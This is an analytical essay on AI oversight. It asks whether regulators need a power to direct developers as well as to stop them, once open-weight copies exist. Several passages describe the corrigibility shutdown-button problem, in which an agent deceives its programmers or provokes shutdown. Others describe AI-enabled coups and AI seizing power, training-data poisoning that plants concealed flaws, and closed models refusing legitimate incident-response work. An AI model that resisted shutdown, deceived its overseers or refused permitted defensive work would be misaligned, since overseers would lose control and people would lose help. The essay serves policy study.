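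The halt worked because every copy checked something that an outsider could control. It did not recover files that WannaCry had already locked, and it failed on networks that blocked the connection. Versions without a working check appeared within days. A downloaded model normally runs without any such check, and anyone holding a copy could delete one if it existed. But an AI agent built on the model may depend on rented machines, a payment account or a website where it gets instructions. Whoever controls one of these might be able to stop many agents at once, as Hutchins did with copies of WannaCry, at least until the agents' operator finds a substitute.

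### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Early access shortens the time defenders need by letting them start while the ability is still confined to closed models. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase in April 2026. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI announced plans for trusted access in December 2025, after its models' score on hacking competition challenges rose from 27% to 76% in three months. In November 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak customers. It said the model had powered its research on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and others were already using it.

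The most informative figures on results come from a paper on Glasswing, but they are available here only through a social-media summary included in *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The paper compares 13 American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The members disclosed about 120% more flaws, an average of about 36 more a month per firm on top of the previous 29. In-house security staff went from finding around 4 flaws a month to 32. Outside researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards moved to other companies' software, so some of the benefit may have gone to firms outside the programme.

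The true effect is probably smaller than 120%, because Anthropic chose the members and they may have differed from the Chinese firms in many other ways. The gain falls to about 40% when the members are compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which are a more natural comparison. On the same base, that would be about 12 extra disclosed flaws a month, which is still a useful improvement. But users aren't protected until they have installed the fix, and the paper counts only disclosures.

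Access also went mostly to large organisations. In *A year to fix security*, the software developer jyn is glad that both programmes used closed models to repair software before the weights of comparable models came out, but notes that both became paid products after the initial funding. Much of the world's software depends on small projects with no security budget, and attackers can exploit any that defenders have not reached.

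Developers of open-weight models can also give early access, but for a much shorter time. Axios reported that Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave its security partners a two-week head start. That is less than the median time between a Firefox fix becoming visible and its release, and Firefox is one of the faster products to release fixes. The partners could have warned software makers about the worst flaws they found, but few users would have had the fixes before the weights came out.

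Keeping a model restricted also gives defenders less of an advantage if open models are nearly as good. The testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks, according to a WIRED report relayed by Mediafax. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol available only through Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model completed 73%. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where GPT-6 Sol completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with the weaker model.

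### Open models as defensive tools

Defenders can also use open-weight models. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, its staff asked closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to help analyse the attackers' code. The models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attempt to build an exploit, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

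The refusals followed from how developers design such safeguards. Analysing an attack and preparing one can involve the same code and the same questions, so classifiers as cautious as Fable 5's will often block both. A company has little time during a break-in to prove its identity to a developer. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without asking anyone's permission. The model was months behind the best closed ones, but it was more useful to Hugging Face because it did the work they refused to do.

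More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a broader version of this argument in an open letter that month, mainly to persuade policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged that such models carry risks, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open models also let more people examine a system and repair its flaws. Days later, Amodei replied that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

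Attackers gain from the same release, and they may be able to use it sooner. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. The hospitals that still lacked Microsoft's patch two months after its release are good evidence for his view.

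How much releasing a model's weights helps defence depends on who lacked a capable model before. Companies in the Glasswing or Daybreak programmes already had stronger models, so they gain little. Small firms, volunteers who maintain free software and organisations in countries outside the programmes may gain a lot, provided they have the staff to act on what the model finds. A release also immediately helps every attacker who could not get past a hosted model's checks. When a model has a serious new hacking ability, this favours withholding its weights while defenders use the closed version. The argument for openness is stronger once comparable weights are already available, because withholding another model then does little to hinder attackers and may leave some defenders without help.

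A developer could solve Hugging Face's difficulty without open weights by vetting incident-response teams in advance and giving them a version of its model that doesn't refuse such work, as Daybreak is meant to do. This would help only organisations that had joined before an attack, unless developers were also willing, or required, to grant access in an emergency. An open model on a company's own machines is still a sensible backup, because it works even if the hosted service is unavailable.

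### Why biology gives defenders less time

The buffer looks less adequate for biological weapons. A software company can send a finished fix to millions of machines in a day, but biological defences involve manufacturing, clinical trials, and vaccinating or treating people. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she is not a specialist and offers these only as a sketch, but each would be a large project.

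COVID-19 vaccines show roughly how long it can take to build a biological defence. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly eleven months later, which was extraordinarily fast by historical standards. It took about another year for half the world's population to complete a first course. Even if the lag of four to seven months that AISI estimates for hacking applied to biology, the first vaccine would have arrived after the weights. AISI warns that its hacking estimates are not evidence about other abilities, so the lag for biology could be shorter or longer.

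One such buffer may already have run out. Toner cites OpenAI's safety report on its Deep Research system from early 2025, which put the company's models on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the time for building defences had begun. About six months later, in August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which Wallace and colleagues had trained in biology until it roughly matched the hosted model o3 on outside tests. Test scores don't show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory, so this doesn't prove that the danger has arrived. But waiting for such proof before starting on stockpiles or vaccines would probably mean starting too late.

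Defenders have some advantages in biology. Making a pathogen requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so an attack also takes months of work that a model can't do. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen an order without knowing whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a stolen one or a textbook. Unlike a patch for one software flaw, protective equipment and better ventilation work against many airborne diseases, including natural ones.

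While the lag lasts, developers of hosted models can provide another defence by watching for misuse and banning the accounts involved. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News. Developers can't see how a downloaded model is used, so the first sign of such work might be an order for DNA, if the supplier checks it.

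## Whether losing the power to stop calls for a power to direct

Anthropic chose to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Z.ai chose to give its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. If the companies had chosen otherwise, an order to stop would not have helped the defenders, because a company can obey it without giving anyone early access. Similarly, a government that can only forbid things can keep a faulty successor off the market but can't make anyone train a better one.

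A power to stop is authority to forbid or end something, while a power to direct is authority to require a particular action, such as retraining a model or giving defenders access to it. In practice, a developer can always obey an order to stop by doing nothing, but must act to obey a direction.

### From veto to command

The table lists several instruments between a plain veto and a full command, roughly in order of how much an overseer can demand. The last column is a judgement.

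| Instrument | What the developer must do | Example | Use against copies already out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Not release the model, or stop offering it | The June 2026 order against Fable 5 | None |
| Approval with conditions | Meet the conditions or give up the release | The return of Fable 5 with a new classifier | Indirect, if the conditions include help for defenders |
| Ordered mitigation | Reduce a risk in a model it already supplies | Article 93 of the EU AI Act | A corrected version for holders who want one |
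| Required access for defenders | Let outsiders use its model to find and fix weaknesses | Glasswing and Daybreak do this, but voluntarily | Fixes that work whoever holds the copies |
| Ordered training or production | Make something it would not otherwise make | The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 | A corrected successor or a defensive tool |
| Public operation | Hand over its model, or nothing if the government trains its own | Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025 | The government can look for weaknesses itself |

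Approval with conditions is still a form of veto, because the developer can refuse the conditions and give up the release. Article 93 goes further by letting the European Commission demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk in a model already on the market. A provider might still avoid the work by leaving Europe. That would end European access to a hosted model, but it would leave all the downloaded copies of an open-weight model in place, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept leaving as a sufficient response in that case.

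A duty to report is the mildest kind of direction. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers tell the government about their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. A report doesn't fix anything by itself, but an overseer has to know about a theft of weights to respond to it.

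### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The same Act is also the closest thing in American law to a power to command an AI developer. President Truman signed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and later presidents have used it well beyond wartime. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists its use for energy supplies for California, hurricane relief in Puerto Rico, and baby formula during the 2022 shortage.

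In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, whose contract prohibited the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted those restrictions removed, and on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. If it refused, the government might end its contract, designate it a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Act. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a senior defence official described a broader aim of making Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards.

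Amodei called two of the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security (Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal*). Anthropic refused the demand. On Friday night Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*. The same day Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also restricted military contractors' use of its products. The company later challenged the designation in court. The government had threatened to direct the company but instead restricted the use of its products.

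A court might well have blocked the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the answer depends on what the government asks for:

- **Priority.** The president can put the government at the front of the queue for a service the company already sells. The government uses this power regularly, and nobody in the dispute questioned it.
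- **New terms for the same model.** The government could have demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions. It could then have relied on its power to allocate services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. The wording is very broad, but presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War.
- **Retraining.** A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly say that the government can make a company produce something it doesn't already make. By default, a regulation under the Act lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply.

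The government could argue that the Act lets it order retraining, because the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology. Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to do this. The FBI had relied on a much weaker statute, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger case. But a court would also have had to decide whether training a model is a form of speech. If it is, an order to retrain might force the company to express values it rejects.

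Rozenshtein analysed a demand to remove safeguards, but most of the reasoning applies equally to a demand to add them. An order to train a safer successor would also require the developer to make a new product. An order to let power companies or software makers use an existing model would require the developer to supply something it already has, and the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. American law may therefore support ordering early access for defenders better than it supports ordering safer successors.

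### Shutting down and correcting

Research on AI systems that might resist their makers usefully distinguishes stopping a system from correcting it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive them, and should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it when it creates new agents.

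They describe shutdown as "a brute form of correction". It ends the bad behaviour, but the programmers still have to find the fault and change the system. With ordinary software this is easy, since they can stop the program and modify it as they like. When other people hold copies, the developer can do all this to its own copy, but the others stay unchanged.

The condition about new agents is the closest to the problem of copies. If an agent shuts down on request but has already built other agents that won't, its programmers don't really have control. A government is in much the same position when a developer publishes its model's weights and then obeys an order to stop.

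Soares and colleagues also show that an agent may try to influence whether anyone stops it. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for continuing its work and some other number for shutting down when somebody presses a button. There is a 50% chance of a press, which the agent can lower to 10% or raise to 90% by interfering. If it interferes and then goes on working, it loses one point. The numbers are invented. The table gives the agent's average score for each choice.

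| Points for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent that gets too little utility from shutting down does best by preventing its programmers from pressing the shutdown button, for instance by deceiving them, while one that gets too much does best by provoking them into pressing it, perhaps through deliberate harm. The agent lacks a reason to interfere only when both outcomes have the same utility. Balancing them solves only part of the problem, and Soares and colleagues knew of no rule that met all their conditions, including the one about successors.

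A company has some incentives similar to those of a utility-maximising agent, although it is not one. Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days after Amazon reported a bypass. A developer that expects such a suspension each time it admits a fault has a reason to search less hard for faults or to understate them. An overseer who can only order a halt might therefore lose information that correction depends on. The risks of lawsuits, lost customer trust and employees speaking out give developers reasons to look for faults and report them accurately. A power to direct would not necessarily help, since developers might fear orders as much as suspensions.

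### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for a power to direct has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Orders to stop do not reach copies whose holders refuse to obey.
2. What can still reduce the harm from those copies lies in successors and defences.
3. Forbidding things does not produce successors or defences.
4. Therefore overseers need a power to direct developers.

Premise 1 is true of a single copy on hardware the holder owns. It is less true of large operations, because cloud companies and hosts can still refuse to run them. These partial halts matter when the harm requires scale, but do very little when one machine and a few good answers from the model are enough to cause it.

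Premise 2 is too strong, because police can arrest a criminal who uses a copy and governments can threaten to retaliate against a state that does. It also leaves open who provides the defences, and many of them come from outside AI companies. Mozilla fixes flaws in Firefox, hospitals install the patches, and suppliers of synthetic DNA check their customers' orders. An AI developer contributes access to its strongest model, knowledge of what that model can do, and retraining, which affects only those holders of copies who switch to the retrained version. So even complete power over developers would cover only part of what reduces harm, and governments may reduce harm more through rules about hospital software.

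Premise 3 is literally true, since a developer can satisfy any prohibition by doing nothing. But developers usually want to sell their models, and a government can use that to get corrections it has no authority to order.

The conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that only a command will produce enough of these remedies in time. Most of the disagreement is about this unstated premise.

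### Getting corrections without commands

#### A veto with conditions

Fable 5 is the best example of a veto that led to a correction. The June letter demanded only a stop, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* treats the letter as a novel use of export-control powers. Yet Anthropic trained a new classifier while it negotiated, and the ban became an approval process without any change in the law. When the controls were lifted, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

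Anthropic also promised more than repairs to the model. It would give government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, along with help from its technical staff. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set up joint research teams, and provide computing power for government tests. It would also take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Of these promises, the clearinghouse matters most for copies outside anyone's control, because fixing a vulnerability protects people from every model that could have exploited it. Some of the promises extended work Anthropic was already doing, so it might have made them without the suspension.

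This kind of influence lasts only while a developer is waiting for approval. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model in March and plans no other release for a year. In May, researchers discover that the model is dangerously good at attacking hospital equipment. A government with only a veto has no approval to withhold. It could threaten to suspend the developer's other products until the developer helped, but that would effectively be a command, and courts might object to suspending one product because of another's faults.

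Negotiation can also take too long. Restoring Fable 5 took nearly three weeks, which was acceptable because nobody could use the model in the meantime. With published weights, attackers keep working during the negotiations, and GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build each of its attacks on Firefox. A command would speed up only some remedies. A developer can open accounts for defenders within a day, but retraining a model takes weeks or months, whoever orders it. A developer that disputes an order under the Defense Production Act would also probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it. Rozenshtein says getting a suspension can take only days.

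A veto also has little effect on a developer abroad. The United States could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 by threatening to withhold approval, nor could it have ordered Moonshot to retrain the model. Foreign copies are therefore a reason to direct domestic developers to help with defences, which work against anyone's copies, but hardly a reason to order those developers to build successor models.

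#### Liability, purchases and bargains

A government can also reward corrections financially or penalize neglect. Under a liability rule, a developer that could have prevented a harm would have to pay for it. The founder of Drupal, widely used software for building websites, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Developers would answer for training, testing and release, product makers for what their products can do, and users for deliberate misuse.

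Drupal gets corrections to people who hold copies of its software without commanding them. When somebody privately reports a flaw, Drupal's security team keeps it confidential while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix with a warning to upgrade. The project can't force anyone to install the fix, and a fraudster who runs a Drupal site has no reason to care about the warning. But most site owners want to keep attackers out, so the fix is useful to them.

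Liability works less well for the worst cases. A catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns, which limits how much the threat of paying for it can deter the developer. Investigators may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used. And a company that has gone bankrupt since it published its weights has nothing left to pay with.

A government can get new things made by offering to buy them. During the pandemic, the US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines before regulators had approved any, and several companies competed to supply them. It also used the Defense Production Act to get manufacturers the supplies they needed, but it did not have to order anyone to invent a vaccine. A government could pay for tests of widely used free software, or for a corrected version of an old open-weight model. Money doesn't persuade every seller, though,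 and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms knowing that it might lose its contract.

The leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the conservative think tank Manhattan Institute, proposes granting this protection on the condition that developers who use it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Holders of older models would then know that a tested successor was coming and could plan to switch.

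The trade would probably work for ordinary companies, which now often pick Chinese models because American releases are irregular. But every scheduled release creates more copies that nobody can recall. The institute thinks that some models are strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and unlikely to give away their developers' secrets, but concedes that there may be few of them. If there were none left, an evaluator would have to choose between stopping the releases that the public was supposed to get from the trade and approving a dangerous one.

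The Defense Production Act also has a section on voluntary agreements, which Trump used in June 2026 to bring weapons manufacturers together over shortages, CBS News reports in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Companies that join such an agreement get some protection from antitrust claims. AI developers could perhaps plan joint defences under the same section without waiting for Congress. The administration prefers cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that in September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Cooperation is easy to start, but any company can leave when its interests change.

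#### Governments building defences themselves

Governments can also do much of the work without developers. Truth on the Market notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws, then released the resulting systems as open source. Anyone can run them, including the small software projects that Glasswing and Daybreak mostly leave out. A government can also replace old hospital equipment, stockpile protective masks and hire people to fix neglected free software.

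The objection is persuasive for most of this work, which needs money and staff more than power over an AI company. It is weaker where a defence depends on the strongest closed model. The teams in DARPA's contest used commercial models, which AI companies supplied willingly. But if a model with new hacking abilities has been stolen, the government needs to know which vulnerabilities that model can find, and only the developer and the thief have a copy.

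A government that operated its own leading model would not have to ask a private developer for help. But training one would be extremely expensive, and private developers might have moved ahead by the time it was ready. Taking a copy of a private model would be quicker, but would give thieves another place to steal it from.

#### Moving the veto earlier

The remaining alternative is for the government to stop a dangerous model before any copies get out. For models that nobody has published or stolen yet, this is better than any later remedy because it leaves nothing to repair. A veto before training would mean there were no weights to steal.

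An overseer who decides earlier knows less about the model. Testers can examine a model before its release, but before training an overseer has only forecasts based on the planned size and data, and would inevitably block some models that would have turned out harmless. The Drupal founder would allow a government to block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than other available tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he thought one would come eventually.

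His second condition is hard to meet while Chinese developers are only months behind. The American government has also left open-weight models out of the voluntary tests that could supply such evidence, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In any case, an earlier veto can't affect Kimi K3 or other models already released.

These alternatives leave a few situations in which only a command would help. A developer might have the best model for finding an urgent weakness and refuse to let defenders use it, or it might discover that its weights were stolen and not tell anyone. Emergency duties to give access and report thefts would deal with both. The case for ordering a developer to train a successor is much weaker, because training is slow, the people a government worries about would not replace their copies with the successor, and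 a government that wants a corrected model can usually pay for one.

### What someone seizing power could do with it

People who want to seize a country usually need many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can carry out orders slowly. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI agents could do much of the work of soldiers and officials, and be far more loyal. A ruler who no longer needed people's labour would have less reason to listen to them. The essay also warns that one group could get so far ahead in AI research that no rival could restrain it. It assumes that engineers have largely solved the problem of making AI obey its operators, which its author admits is a lot to assume.

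A power to stop can also be abused. A president could suspend the model of a company that had criticised him, but unless the order exempted the government, he couldn't use the model either. With a power to direct, he could demand priority access to the model or exclusive use of it, or order the developer to retrain it to obey him even when he broke the law. If the government already operated the model, he might not need to ask anyone outside the government.

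The February dispute shows that the same legal power can serve opposite aims, though it was nothing like a coup. Safety advocates would make models safer with a power to order training, whereas the Pentagon official wanted to use one to remove safeguards. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. The lack of precedent gave Anthropic some protection, and a new law could create that precedent even if it were written for good reasons.

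*The Alignment Trap*, another LessWrong essay, makes this point more broadly, arguing that some measures for keeping AI under human control could help people gain dangerous amounts of power. One reader agreed with many of its concerns but thought many of the alternatives were worse. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, also on LessWrong, suggests that the two dangers could reinforce each other. People attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to control them. If those systems had aims of their own, they could then very easily take power for themselves. A power meant to control runaway models could therefore make losing control of one more likely if the wrong person used it.

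Some directions are much less dangerous than others, and the difference depends more on who receives the model and who decides how it behaves than on whether the order requires action. An order to give a thousand software makers access to a model spreads its abilities among people with different interests, while an order to give only the president's office access concentrates them. Article 93 lets the Commission demand a repair without getting the model for its own use.

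### Limits on a power to direct

It is hard to say which limits on a power to direct would work. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that only a few dozen people work on the danger of AI-enabled power concentration, and that too few have tried anything for anyone to know yet what works. The main proposals are old ones that legislators already use elsewhere.

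A statute can define what an overseer may order. In 1952 Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress to do so. A law on AI could authorise orders to give defenders access, report a theft or repair a specified fault. It could also forbid any order that removes safeguards or makes a model serve an officeholder personally.

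The Defense Production Act is a poor template for such a law because its language is so open-ended. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has the opposite worry, that any regulatory regime for AI would be obsolete 48 hours after it had gone through the process. That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but lawmakers can still strictly limit the kinds of order they allow and leave the technical details to each order. A kind of order such as "give these hospitals access" does not go out of date with the next model.

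**Expiry dates** force legislators to reconsider a power, but an end date for a whole law may only lead to routine renewals. Congress has extended the Defense Production Act many times since 1950. A stricter rule would make each order lapse after perhaps 30 days unless a court renewed it. The law also has to prevent a president from setting its limits aside. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how Trump waived some of the Act's requirements to spend money on oil production and refining.

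**Divided authority** means that no single body can find the danger, issue the order and judge whether the order is legal. A technical body such as CAISI might establish the fault, a separate regulator issue the order, and a court hear objections. Treasury Secretary Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. This would keep some distance between the president and the developers. But it would also give companies a significant say in safety reviews, so it would restrain an overreaching government better than a careless developer.

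Some people who study the problem also want several branches of government to have the best AI systems, so that the executive is not the only one with access. Independent companies are also a check on the executive. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in February partly because it had its own lawyers and other customers. A government-owned developer would have found it much harder to refuse.

**Outside review** has to cover the changes to the model as well as the legality of the order. An auditor who sees only the finished weights could miss a hidden loyalty. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 documents planted in the training data gave a model a concealed flaw. Auditors would therefore need access to the order, the data and the training process, and permission to publish what they found.

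All this takes time, and defenders may have only hours. An order to open accounts for hospital security teams could take effect immediately and end within days unless a court confirmed it. If the order proved unjustified, the developer could close the accounts. An order to retrain a model could wait for the court, because the training would take weeks or months anyway.
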